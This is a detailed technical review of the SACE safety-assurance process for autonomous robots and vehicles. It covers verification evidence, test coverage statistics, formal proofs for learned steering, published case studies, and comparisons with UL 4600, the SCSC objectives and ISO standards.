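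- If the car enters in front of the cyclist, engineers may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect the cyclist or detected them and misjudged the gap, so they may not know what to fix.
- If the robot stops in an empty corridor or drives safely past a person, engineers may not know whether it did so for a good reason.
- SACE's guide words for perception, such as "part of" and "other than", need an output to apply to. Without a list of detected objects, analysts can apply them only to the final movement.
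- The system has to recognise when it leaves its ODM. A network that produces only a path gives no direct sign that it has done so.

Some models also produce a written description of the scene or reasons for an action. These may help engineers investigate a failure, but they are not a substitute for a world model unless engineers can show that the action depends on them. For example, a robot might output "a person is ahead" and still fail to brake.

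The training data creates another difficulty. In AMLAS, developers have to show that their data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Paterson and colleagues, for example, require every road sign in the data to be one found on UK roads, so they propose removing irrelevant signs from a set of German images. A vision-language-action model may start from a general model trained on a vast collection of images and text. A robot manufacturer that buys such a model probably cannot inspect or clean that collection. Paterson and colleagues say that their work mainly concerns traditional learned components, not generative models such as large language models.

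Habli and colleagues allow for this by giving general-purpose models a separate argument, which can support the argument for a specific use. The general argument covers whether a model's capabilities could cause unacceptable outcomes, with an emphasis on risks such as misuse and deception. Even if convincing, it would not show that the robot detects a kneeling technician, so the manufacturer would still need evidence from its own building, robot and task. The manufacturer would also have to extend the ODM to include the instructions people may give, since "hurry, the meeting has started" could change how the robot drives.

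A more practical design would add a separate safety monitor, such as a laser sensor that can apply the brakes whatever the main network commands. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to take account of such backups when they allocate requirements, because a part that does not use machine learning may reduce the burden on one that does. The benefit depends on how often both fail together:

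P(both miss) = P(network misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the network misses).

If the network misses one person in 1,000 and the monitor detects nine out of ten of those people, the chance of missing a person falls to one in 10,000. Testing the monitor on people the network already detects would not establish the nine-in-ten rate. The monitor will also sometimes stop the robot for objects that are not there, so the engineers would have to analyse those stops as separate hazardous scenarios.

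## Verification evidence for the whole system

In the eighth stage of SACE, engineers gather evidence that the system meets its safety requirements in its operating context. They check the components, subsystems and whole system, each against its own requirements. They need evidence for the whole system because an assembled office robot may fail to stop for people even if its perception software finds almost everyone in its test images and its brakes work perfectly on a test bench.

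Hawkins and colleagues divide the verification work among four documents. One requirement is that the robot stop at least 0.6 metres short of a person standing 2.5 metres ahead.

- In the verification strategy, engineers explain their general approach and why the activities together provide enough evidence. They might simulate thousands of encounters and then repeat a few hundred with the real robot.
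- In the verification plan, they specify each test, the result it requires, the tools and the test environment, and justify these choices.
- In the verification log, they record what they did, when and who did it, along with any problems, fixes and decisions.
- In the verification results, they report the outcomes and, where necessary, explain why these show that the robot meets the requirement.

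### The 2026 revision

The table compares this stage in version 1.1 with the first version by Hawkins and colleagues.

| | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Choose testing, formal verification or both | Also explain how the activities work together |
| Planned activities and their justification | In the log | In a new verification plan |
| Log | Written before the tests | A record of what happened |
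| Simulation | Justify that the test environment is representative | Also justify that the simulation tools and models are valid enough for the claims |
| Argument pattern | One diagram | An overview, with separate diagrams for testing and formal verification |
| Trustworthiness of the process | No claim | A claim in each branch |
| Accuracy of the formal model | Part of the claim that the formal properties hold | Part of the claim that the analysis is sufficient |

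The main improvement is that version 1.1 separates what engineers planned from what they did. Suppose they plan 200 stopping tests, and the robot fails 12 because its sensor is loose. They tighten the sensor and repeat those 12 tests, and the robot passes them all. Under version 1, an assessor could have received a "log" of 200 planned tests and a report of 200 passes, because this stage did not require a record of fixes. Under version 1.1, the log should include the loose sensor. The assessor can then ask whether it might work loose again in service, and whether the other 188 tests are still valid.

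The new diagrams also make it easier to accept a proof but question whether it applies to the real system. In version 1, the accuracy of the formal model supported the claim that the properties were satisfied. Version 1.1 has separate claims that the properties hold in the model and that the properties and model are good enough to show that the real system meets its requirement.

The revised text still assigns claim G8.2 to testing and G8.6 to formal verification. Those numbers were correct in version 1, but G8.2 is now the claim about formal verification and G8.6 concerns the test platform. Engineers should complete G8.1 if they use testing and G8.2 if they use formal verification.

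### Evidence from testing

To show through testing that the robot meets a requirement, engineers need to support four claims, G8.3 to G8.6. The results are the evidence for G8.3, the plan for G8.4 and G8.6, and the log for G8.5.

| Claim | Evidence for the office robot | How it could be false while the others are true |
|---|---|---|
| G8.3: The robot passed the tests | Measured stopping distances for every run | The robot stops only 0.4 m from one of the test dummies |
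| G8.4: The tests are sufficient | An analysis of which people, floors and lighting the tests cover | Every dummy stands upright, and nobody tests a kneeling one |
| G8.6: The test platform represents the real robot | A comparison of the test robot's weight, brakes and software with those of the finished product | The test robot carries no packages, so it stops sooner than a loaded one |
| G8.5: The testing process is trustworthy | Calibration records, the testers' qualifications and a complete history of the runs | A tester estimates the distances by eye; they happen to be right, but nobody has good reason to believe them |

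G8.6 covers only the robot, but Hawkins and colleagues also want engineers to justify that the test environment represents the real one. If a team tested the finished robot in a laboratory where the floor had much better grip than the office floor, G8.6 would be true but the results would be misleading. A claim in the formal verification branch covers both the system and its environment, and the testing branch would benefit from the same wording.

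Assessors also need to compare the documents with each other. G8.4 relies on the plan, but testers may not have carried out every test in it. If they ran only 180 of 200 planned tests and the system passed them all, the plan would still look thorough and the results would look perfect.

### Four kinds of coverage

Hawkins and colleagues note that no accepted standard defines how to test autonomous systems, which makes it harder to justify a set of tests as sufficient. They ask engineers to consider how well the tests cover the requirements, the features of the operational domain model (ODM), operating scenarios and edge cases.

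Requirements coverage is the easiest kind of coverage to count. Engineers check that every safety requirement at the relevant tier has at least one test. This is easy to satisfy, because one run in a bright, empty corridor would count as a test of the stopping requirement.

For the ODM, engineers need a sufficient range of values for each feature and a sufficient range of combinations. The earlier example of ten features with four values each has 720 pairs of values. A single run covers 45 of them, so the minimum is 720 ÷ 45 = 16 runs. A real set would usually need somewhat more because some runs repeat pairs that others have covered. Covering every combination of three values, such as a child beside a translucent door in low sunlight, takes at least 64 runs. That is few enough that the engineers have little excuse to stop at pairs. However, if the robot fails in one out of ten encounters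 with a given combination, it has a 90% chance of passing a single run that includes it.

Scenario coverage concerns what happens over time. A test in which a person stands in the corridor does not cover the scenario in which the person steps aside and then turns back for a dropped pen. Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to Zaid Tahir and Rob Alexander's 2020 survey of coverage criteria for self-driving vehicles, but they do not choose a criterion or specify how much coverage is enough. Any measure of coverage will also depend on the list of scenarios, which may be incomplete.

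Because edge cases are rare, hard to predict and potentially serious, engineers should test them more often than the robot would meet them, but this makes the overall pass rate misleading. Suppose half of 1,000 tests are edge cases and the robot fails ten of them, a 1% failure rate across the whole set. If those cases make up one in 10,000 real encounters, they add only about two failures per million encounters. To estimate how often the robot will fail in service, engineers need a separate set of tests that matches what it will meet there.

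### How many encounters are enough

Suppose the building's owner requires the robot to fail to stop for a person in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. If the robot fails with probability *p* in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the engineers need this chance to be no more than 5% when *p* is 0.0001:

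*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

The engineers therefore need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, which takes 150 days at 200 encounters a day. Allowing for one failure would raise this to about 47,400 encounters, or 237 days. If the owner wanted a limit of one failure in a million encounters, the engineers would need about three million failure-free encounters, which would take 41 years.

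The 95% means that a robot that failed once in 10,000 encounters would have only a 5% chance of completing the trial without a failure. That limit is still not very strict, because at 200 encounters a day it allows an average of one failure every 50 days.

The encounters must also be independent and representative. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that successive decisions are at best approximately independent. As with camera frames, repeated encounters with the same people add little evidence. If the robot meets only 60 members of staff and the risk depends mainly on who the person is, the engineers have closer to 60 independent observations than 30,000. If the robot had no failures with those 60 people, the engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it has trouble with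 fewer than about 5% of people.

It can also be hard to tell whether an encounter was a failure. If somebody jumps out of the way, the log may show a safe delivery. If a monitor brakes first, nobody can observe whether the robot would have stopped without it. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors can use earlier data to reconstruct what would have happened, but the answer depends on the assessors' model. Salako and Muhammad also show that records of successes and failures that omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious. The robot's log should therefore record failures to stop for a person separately from stops when nobody was there.

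### When the robot or the building changes

The 30,000 encounters provide evidence about one robot in one set of conditions. Suppose the owner then installs glass partitions, and 5% of encounters take place beside them. If the robot fails in 1% of those, they add 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the failure rate, which is five times the limit. The earlier encounters, though free from failures, no longer represent the conditions the robot operates in.

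A software update can have a similar effect. A retrained network might recognise more people on average but miss people in dark coats whom the old one detected. Even a repair during the trial raises this problem, because the earlier encounters involved a different version of the robot. The engineers could restart the count after every change, but then a robot with monthly updates would never reach 150 days.

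*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to keep some of the evidence gathered before a change of context. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city, and its assessors want to show that its summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000 scenarios. They are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and, before counting any driving, 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most one in 10,000.

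The method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessors would be at least 84.4% confident. Another 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios would raise this to about 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

This is better than treating old evidence as either fully valid or worthless. But most of the final confidence comes from the initial 80%, which the assessors have to justify separately. The example also assumes that the car has not changed, so it does not cover a software update. Its other assumption, that the new conditions are probably no worse, would be hard to make about the glass partitions.

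### Evidence from formal verification

Testing can cover only a sample of encounters. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a model of the system has a specified property in every case the model covers. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain in *ACCESS* that such a proof is never enough by itself, because engineers also need an argument that links the model to the real hardware and software.

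SACE's formal verification branch has four claims that parallel those for testing. The results support G8.7, the log supports G8.9, and the plan supports G8.10 and G8.11.

| Claim | Evidence for the office robot | How it could be false while the others are true |
|---|---|---|
| G8.7: The properties hold in the model | A completed proof | The software finds a case in which the modelled robot stops 0.5 m from the person |
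| G8.10: The properties capture the requirement's intent | A review by the people who wrote the requirement | The property is that the robot stops whenever it *detects* a person, so a robot that misses everyone satisfies it |
| G8.11: The model represents the robot and its surroundings | Measurements of the brakes and floor, and comparisons between the model and real runs | The model assumes more grip than the office floor provides |
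| G8.9: The analysis is trustworthy | Tool versions and settings, and an independent check | An analyst uses an unfamiliar tool and keeps no record of the settings; the proof is correct, but nobody can reproduce it |

The plan is weak evidence for G8.11. Engineers can explain in a plan why they expect the model to be accurate, but they have to compare the model with the real robot to find out whether it is. They should add the results of that comparison to the evidence.

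### A proof about learned steering

Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to use formal methods "with caution" for autonomous systems and to combine them with testing. Few developers seem to rely on formal methods. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents on this question, puts simulation-based testing at 20% and automated analysis of models at only 3%.

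In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) combined the two approaches to study cars that steer with a neural network. They used the CARLA driving simulator and trained two small networks for a highway and two for an urban main road. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other also learned from fog, night and low sun. The networks turned camera images directly into steering commands, while ordinary software held the speed at 20 mph. Each network drove three laps in each condition and failed if any part of the car left its lane, so the car's centre could be up to 0.668 metres (2.19 feet) from the centre of the lane.

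For the proof, they took a clear image and a degraded image from the same position and blended them:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s*(*x*_degraded − *x*_clear), with *s* between 0 and 1.

Bound propagation then gave limits on the network's steering for every value of *s*. Ghalan and colleagues calculated how far the steering could move from its value in clear conditions, averaged this over the lap, and certified the network for that condition if the average stayed within a tolerance. The tolerance was about 0.84 degrees, the constant steering error that would use up the car's spare room in 1.85 seconds. They chose 1.85 seconds to fit the highway results, then used the same value on the other road.

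The strength of the fog or darkness could differ at each position. On the urban road, testing ten strengths at each of 133 positions would mean testing 10¹³³ combinations. The proof covered all of these and every strength in between, and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

The table shows the results for the 12 cases with fog, night or low sun. It leaves out the four clear cases, whose deviation from clear conditions was zero by definition.

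| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in lane | 5 | 2 |
| Left lane | 0 | 5 |

Every car stayed in its lane in the cases that the proof had certified. The car also stayed in its lane in two uncertified cases, one in fog and one at night, both with the network trained in all four conditions for the urban road. This network exceeded the tolerance only when the strength of the fog or darkness varied along the road, which the simulated laps did not include. Real fog is often patchy, so the lack of certification is a useful warning.

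On the urban road, the network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun. At the full strength used for those laps, however, its average deviation was only 69% of the tolerance in fog and 37% in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures to intermediate strengths, at which the deviation reached 101% and 187%. Those deviations explain why the proof correctly rejected the network, but they cannot explain why the car left its lane at full strength, where the average deviation was within tolerance.

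The reason may be that the error is averaged over the whole lap. A network whose error is five times the tolerance for a tenth of the lap, and zero elsewhere, would pass because its average error is half the tolerance. But a tenth of the urban lap lasts about 20 seconds, and the car would leave its lane long before those 20 seconds were up. Ghalan and colleagues also tried the worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds would probably be closer to the real requirement.

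In SACE's terms, the proof may fully support G8.7, but G8.10 is doubtful because a small average deviation does not mean that the car stays in its lane. G8.11 is also uncertain, because a blend of two images may differ from real light fog. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard mathematical model of fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted much more strongly to it than to those images. Engineers therefore cannot judge a model of fog just by how realistic it looks.

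The study supports SACE's advice to combine proofs with tests. The proof covered conditions that nobody drove in, and the laps exposed a weakness in the property. But "with caution" does not tell engineers what to do. It would be more useful to tell them to test the system in the worst conditions found by the proof, a step that Ghalan and colleagues leave to future work. SACE also makes the combination optional, since it uses "shall" for requirements but "should" for this advice, and its pattern allows an argument based on formal verification alone.

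Simulation evidence needs the same caution. The images used in the proof and the laps used to check it came from the same simulator, so their agreement is little evidence that the proof holds on a real road.

### Proofs in new surroundings and on real robots

Engineers can also assess whether a formal model still fits when the environment changes. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) represented a system's perception errors as ranges of probabilities and used these to prove a minimum chance of success. They then collected data in other environments and calculated the probability that the new error rates fell within the original ranges.

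In a simulated task of moving to a target, this probability was between 65% and 78% when conditions had not changed. It was zero in ten environments with large changes, where the success rate fell to about half or less. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller changes because they could not tell whether the model still applied, although those are the cases where engineers would most need help. They also used the median across all positions, so perception could be badly wrong in a large minority of places, such as every corridor with glass walls, with little effect on the result.

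Two studies from 2026 applied proofs about learned robots outside simulation. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes an indoor robot with a separate safety module that uses laser measurements. The proof covered 77.1% of the module's possible inputs, and a protective shield activated in 7.8% of the robot's steps. The guarantee depends on properly calibrated safety sensors, but a properly calibrated laser may still fail to detect a glass wall.

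*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 laboratory trials of a wheeled robot. The robot completed its task in 90.0% of these trials, compared with 98.3% in simulation. Its safety rate was 99.2% in the laboratory and 99.1% in simulation. If the safety rate is the share of trials that were safe, about four of the 500 laboratory trials were unsafe. Even 500 trials without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in 167, with 95% confidence.

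## Use of SACE in practice and comparison with other guidance

The University of York first issued SACE in July 2022, but few people have published accounts of using it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete SACE safety case for a system in service, or an independent assessment of one. Companies, especially in defence, may have written safety cases that they keep confidential. In version 1.1, York promises fuller examples from "planned case studies and future experiments".

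All the published uses of SACE are partial. Osborne and colleagues' work on delivery robots tested only the decision analysis in the second stage. A railway study turned SACE into a new method but did not use that method to produce a safety case. A team that included two of SACE's authors applied the process to an early design for a nuclear glovebox. The only account without a SACE author is about an underwater vehicle. There appear to be no comparable accounts for cars, aircraft, mines or medical devices.

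### A railway method based on SACE

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) adapts SACE for self-driving trains. The adapted method, SACRED (Safe Autonomy of Complex Railway Environments within a Digital space), is designed for systems that exist only as a concept. The paper uses a proposed driverless light railway in Berlin as its example and concentrates on front-mounted cameras that detect obstacles. Siemens Mobility supported the work.

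SACRED has seven steps. The last column of the table gives the closest stage of SACE, although the match is only approximate.

| SACRED step | What engineers do | Closest SACE stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept assurance | Turn the idea into an operational domain model (ODM) and a description of the main scenario | 1 |
| 2. Hazard identification | Look for hazards in the environment and in the history of earlier systems | 2 |
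| 3. Requirements capture | Check the hazards and work out the best responses, for example by interviewing train drivers | 2 and 3 |
| 4. Hazard classification | Rank the hazards again; if new ones have emerged, revise the ODM and repeat steps 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 5. Failure management | Plan for serious hazards and for failures to detect them | 6 |
| 6. Design assurance | Compare the imagined system with available technology | 5 |
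| 7. Safe operating concept | Combine the results into limits and conditions for safe operation | 3 |

The interviews with drivers are a useful addition. A driver may know that teenagers cross the line through a particular gap in the fence on Friday nights, which an engineer would not learn from a map.

SACRED also moves the safe operating concept (SOC) to the end of the process. In SACE, engineers write the SOC before they design the system, whereas in SACRED they write it after they have checked what current technology can do. This order makes sense for a feasibility study. Suppose a train travels at 100 km/h, takes 1 second to respond and slows at 1 metre per second squared. It needs about 414 metres to stop. If the best available camera can reliably detect a person only 200 metres away, the train would have to travel at no more than about 68 km/h. The railway company could then decide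 whether such a slow service was worth building. The risk is that engineers will write an SOC that describes what the technology can do, even if that isn't safe enough.

Hunter and colleagues label each hazard as physical or digital, depending on whether it concerns the real world or its representation in a computer. A person on the track would be a physical hazard, and a camera system misclassifying that person as a signpost would presumably be a digital one. SACE treats this kind of error as a possible cause of a hazardous scenario, so a new camera does not change the list of scenarios. SACRED's users would probably have to revise their list of digital hazards with each new camera.

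The paper describes the method but does not include a list of hazards or a safety case for the Berlin railway. Hunter and colleagues could do little testing because the railway was hypothetical. They left a full account of the steps and of the physical and digital categories to later work. SACRED has no separate steps for operation outside the ODM or for verification. The paper shows that researchers close to SACE can adapt it to another industry, but it provides no evidence about whether the adapted method finds the right hazards.

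### An underwater vehicle

*The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) applies SACE to a defence demonstrator. The vehicle's designers had used model-based engineering, in which engineers keep the design in a connected set of computer models instead of separate documents. King and Nair combined SACE with a similar approach to safety, called model-based safety assurance.

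They already knew of both methods but "struggled to find evidence" that anyone had used them on real systems, particularly in defence, so they had to work out some details of applying SACE themselves. Their experience is informative because neither of them wrote SACE. A team that wants to use SACE still needs to allow time to interpret the guidance as well as to carry out its 31 activities.

Linked models could help with one of SACE's practical problems, tracing the effects of a design change. If the designers replace a sonar, for example, they can use the model to find every requirement and safety analysis that depends on it. As with rich traceability, this works only if engineers have recorded the links.

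The vehicle was a demonstrator, so this work is not evidence about the safety of a fleet in regular service.

### The nuclear glovebox

Technicians who handle radioactive material often use a glovebox, a sealed container with gloves built into its walls. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes a robotic glovebox that would use AI to help prepare and process nuclear material. The team used SACE to build confidence in the initial design. Matt Osborne and Richard Hawkins, who co-wrote SACE, also worked on the paper.

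The team offered the safety case as an example to a "regulatory sandbox" run by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In a sandbox, regulators and companies discuss a new technology before anyone applies for permission to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency had tried this approach in 2023 with two uses of AI, one a robotic glovebox.

In that pilot, ONR considered two ways to use the robot. A person could operate its arms remotely while the AI resisted dangerous movements through the controls, or the robot could work by itself under remote supervision. The main hazards were a leak and harm to the operator. The participants reached several conclusions:

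- They did not think it was possible to put a reliability figure on the AI component, and feared that doing so could encourage the wrong behaviour.
- The most important change for autonomous operation would be a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could apply in a fault.
- Conventional software could check the arm's movements one at a time.
- After a fault, the system should put itself in a safe state and give the operator enough time to decide what to do.
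- Developers should lock the AI software and control any changes to it, because software that continues to learn in use would be very hard to justify.

The stronger container shows why engineers should analyse the whole system. If the arm can push with a force of 200 newtons and the wall can withstand 400, the arm cannot break the wall by pushing, whatever the AI does, so the engineers would not need to show that the AI never pushes too hard. They would still have to consider sharp tools, which could cut through a seal or glove with much less force.

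The first conclusion conflicts with AMLAS, which calls for explicit criteria for acceptable risk. If engineers cannot quantify the AI's reliability, they cannot divide the system's permitted risk between the AI and the other parts. The safest response is to assume that the AI will fail and make the container and conventional controls sufficient by themselves. This could work for a glovebox, but not for a car, which cannot drive without relying on its perception.

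Regulators, operators and contractors discussed the glovebox in workshops, but the pilot was not an independent assessment of the SACE safety case. ONR stressed that it had not reached a definitive position on regulating AI. The University of York later continued related research in a project called AID, in which Hawkins and three colleagues investigated how to apply reinforcement learning safely to a robotic arm in a glovebox.

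### The nuclear regulator's 2026 reports

ONR commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from the consultancy Adelard. The study cites other work by York researchers, including *Mind the Gaps*, but its bibliography lists neither SACE nor AMLAS. Its general advice is still close to SACE's, because it recommends that engineers consider the entire system before they analyse the hazards of the AI component.

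Adelard also explain that the UK nuclear industry justifies computer-based systems in two parts. The developer shows that it followed excellent practice throughout production, and somebody else independently and thoroughly assesses whether the finished system is fit for purpose. SACE fits the first part well, but a SACE safety case might not meet the second by itself. SACE recommends independent reviews of several documents, and an operator would need more than those reviews.

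Both parts are difficult for learned components. Developers have no settled good practice to follow, and independent testers often have to treat the trained model as a black box. Adelard point out that when such a model passes two tests, testers cannot safely assume that it will behave similarly on inputs between them. Adelard also doubt that any amount of testing would give as much confidence in many AI components as engineers expect for conventional software.

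York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy was a partner in a second sandbox, which examined two uses of supervised learning to analyse images. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) refers to AMLAS in a footnote, but SACE is not among the six reference documents in its annex. The choice of examples may explain this. Software that marks possible defects in an image for a human inspector doesn't act by itself, so its developers have more use for AMLAS than for SACE.

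ONR describes good practice for AI in the nuclear sector as "yet to be validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny". British nuclear law mostly sets goals and lets operators choose how to meet them. An operator could therefore use SACE, but would have to persuade ONR that the resulting safety case was good enough. ONR's 2026 findings are not a formal regulatory position.

### What would show that SACE works

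SACE could improve safety by helping engineers find hazards they would otherwise miss and by helping reviewers reject unsafe systems. The case studies do not measure either effect, because none includes a comparable team that worked without SACE.

No one appears to have compared the complete SACE process directly with another method, as Leveson's colleagues have compared STPA with traditional analysis. The closest comparison is Osborne and colleagues' test of their decision analysis against HAZOP-UML. The full HAZOP-UML analysis added no requirements for the robots, but the test covered only one of SACE's eight stages and doesn't show that SACE finds hazards that other methods miss.

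Researchers could compare SACE with an established method by giving several teams the same description of a robot with 20 known hazards and asking half of the teams to use each method. If the SACE teams found 14 hazards on average and the others found 12, with a standard deviation of 3 in each group, the researchers would need about 36 teams for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each team had three people and took two weeks, the experiment would require 432 person-weeks. If the SACE teams instead found 16 hazards on average, nine teams for each method would be enough.

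Such an experiment would measure only the hazards the researchers already knew about. They would also need to build the robot, run supervised trials and check which teams had predicted the problems that occurred. They should record each team's hours, since a method that takes four times as long to find two more hazards may not be worthwhile.

In a separate experiment, researchers could test the finished arguments by inserting serious mistakes into some safety cases, such as an ODM that omits glass doors, and asking independent reviewers whether they would approve each system. If reviewers approved the faulty SACE cases as often as faulty cases in another format, SACE's diagrams would have added little protection. The experiment would also test Leveson's concern about motivated reasoning.

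Accident rates would be the most direct evidence of whether SACE improves safety, but they would take years to collect. Companies that choose SACE may also be more careful in other ways, so a lower accident rate among them would not prove that SACE caused it.

### How SACE compares with other guidance

The University of York recommends that SACE's users also know about UL 4600 (misprinted as "UL4000" in version 1.1 of SACE) and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives for autonomous systems. Car manufacturers also use ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, and ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems. These documents differ mainly in the work engineers do to follow them.

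| Guidance | Scope | Approach | After deployment | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACE, version 1.1 (2026) | Autonomous systems in any industry | A process with argument patterns | Outside its scope | Left to AMLAS or other guidance |
| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | Autonomous products, especially road vehicles | A list of what a safety case must address | Covered, with continuing measurement | Included in the list |
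| SCSC objectives, version 4 (2024) | Autonomous systems in any industry | Objectives | Covered in part | The main focus |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles | A process for hazards that arise without a fault | Includes monitoring in the field | Guidance in an annex |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Road vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4 | Guidance on design, verification and validation | Covered | Can be combined with ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in vehicles |

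UL 4600 is closest to SACE in purpose because it also covers safety cases. It contains long lists of topics called prompts. Developers must always address some of them and can omit others if they explain why. They choose their own design process and argument structure. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which measure whether claims in the safety case remain true in service. SACE has no equivalent to these indicators.

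The Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG) of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) first published its safety assurance objectives in 2019. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022) arranges them in three levels: computation, the architecture around it, and the whole platform. The group does not tie the objectives to any development process or argument structure. To make them widely applicable, it sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", which users have to interpret and justify for their own system.

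The working group has also compared its objectives with other draft guidance. SASWG's supporting document, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), either matches the objectives to that guidance or justifies the differences. This comparison is useful for finding missing topics, but it does not show that engineers who follow any of the documents build safer systems.

ISO 21448 is narrower than SACE because a separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults. ISO/TS 5083 combines more of this work for a complete automated driving system, including cybersecurity where it affects safety. Engineers can use ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) for the learned parts. Adelard report that it sets out safety-related properties developers can use to build an argument about an AI system.

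### An unmapped roadwork

Suppose a road crew closes a lane overnight and uses cones to direct traffic onto the other side of the road. The old lane markings are still visible, and a worker controls the traffic with a stop sign. A self-driving car arrives in the morning with a map that shows none of this.

Engineers using SACE would first decide whether the ODM includes roadworks. If it does, they would analyse the car's options when cones and lane markings conflict. They might then write this requirement: *When cones direct traffic across a lane marking, the car shall follow the cones or stop before reaching them.* They would set more specific requirements for perception and planning, and verify the car's behaviour. If the ODM excludes roadworks, they would have to show that the car recognises the cones in time and has a safe response. Stopping might not be safe if it blocks the only open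 lane.

With ISO 21448, engineers would treat the conflict between cones and markings as a triggering condition, one that can set off hazardous behaviour. They would test the car in known versions of this situation and look for unknown ones, such as cones that have fallen over. Then they would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. With ISO/TS 5083, they would consider similar questions across the whole driving system, including how the car reaches a minimal risk condition and what the manufacturer learns from vehicles in service.

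The SCSC objectives would direct more attention to the learned perception software. Its developers would have to show that their training data represents the required behaviour, perhaps including cones that lead into an oncoming lane. They would also have to protect against harm when conditions in service differ from the training data.

An engineer using UL 4600 would go through its prompts about maps, changes to the road and people working on it, and might realize from them that a worker could direct traffic with a hand signal instead of a sign. An engineer using SACE would discover this only if they had included such signals in the ODM or found them while reviewing scenarios. UL 4600 includes many known problems in its prompts, so new developers don't have to think of them all again. However, an engineer can't learn from the prompts how a particular car will respond, so they still need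 an analysis like the one in SACE.

Safety performance indicators would also help after deployment. Suppose the safety case contains a claim that a car will enter a coned-off area no more than once per million miles. If the claim were true, the expected number of such events in the fleet's first 300,000 miles would be at most 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be at most about 4%. If two occur, the manufacturer should investigate without waiting for more evidence.

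A manufacturer could sensibly use SACE to organise the analysis, UL 4600's prompts to look for omissions, and its indicators after deployment. This would be more work than following one document, and it would not replace an independent assessment, since the same engineers could repeat a mistaken assumption in every document.

### Remaining gaps in assurance

In a 2025 paper, Burton and colleagues examine why safety arguments for AI-based autonomous systems provide less confidence than those for conventional systems, and propose ways to reduce the uncertainty in them. Hunter and colleagues draw on earlier work by Burton and Benjamin Herd, which traces uncertainty to three sources: the environment is too complex to model fully, sensors observe it imperfectly, and the system interprets those observations with models that may be wrong.

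SACE helps engineers with all three. They describe the environment in the ODM, look for sensing and perception failures in the sixth stage, and analyse decisions in the second. But the three sources can combine in ways that are hard to separate. If a car drives into a coned-off lane, its engineers may have omitted that layout from the ODM, glare may have hidden the cones from the camera, or the software may have detected them and followed the old markings anyway. Engineers could use the causal models that Burton and colleagues recommend to work out how often glare would have to hide the cones to explain the number of errors, and then check whether glare is that common.

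SACE only partly meets Burton and colleagues' aim of complete and consistent requirements. Engineers have to justify how their requirements mitigate each hazardous scenario, but, as the fire exit example showed, they do not have to demonstrate that the requirements are consistent with one another.

According to Burton and colleagues, some uncertainty is unavoidable because the environment and the system are both complex. They therefore call for a "reflective" approach in which engineers repeatedly examine their safety argument and are open about how strong its claims are. SACE's assurance claim points give engineers a place to record their doubts, and its process encourages them to revise earlier work. But SACE provides no scale for the strength of a claim. Two teams could both write that the list of scenarios is "sufficiently complete" even if one is 99% confident and the other 70%.

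Engineers could make this more precise by recording their confidence as a percentage and comparing it with what happens later. Suppose a team is 90% confident in each of ten claims, and three turn out to be false in the first year. If the team's confidence was justified and the claims were independent, the chance of three or more being false was only about 7%. The team would then have good reason to re-examine the other seven claims and to be less confident in its next safety case.
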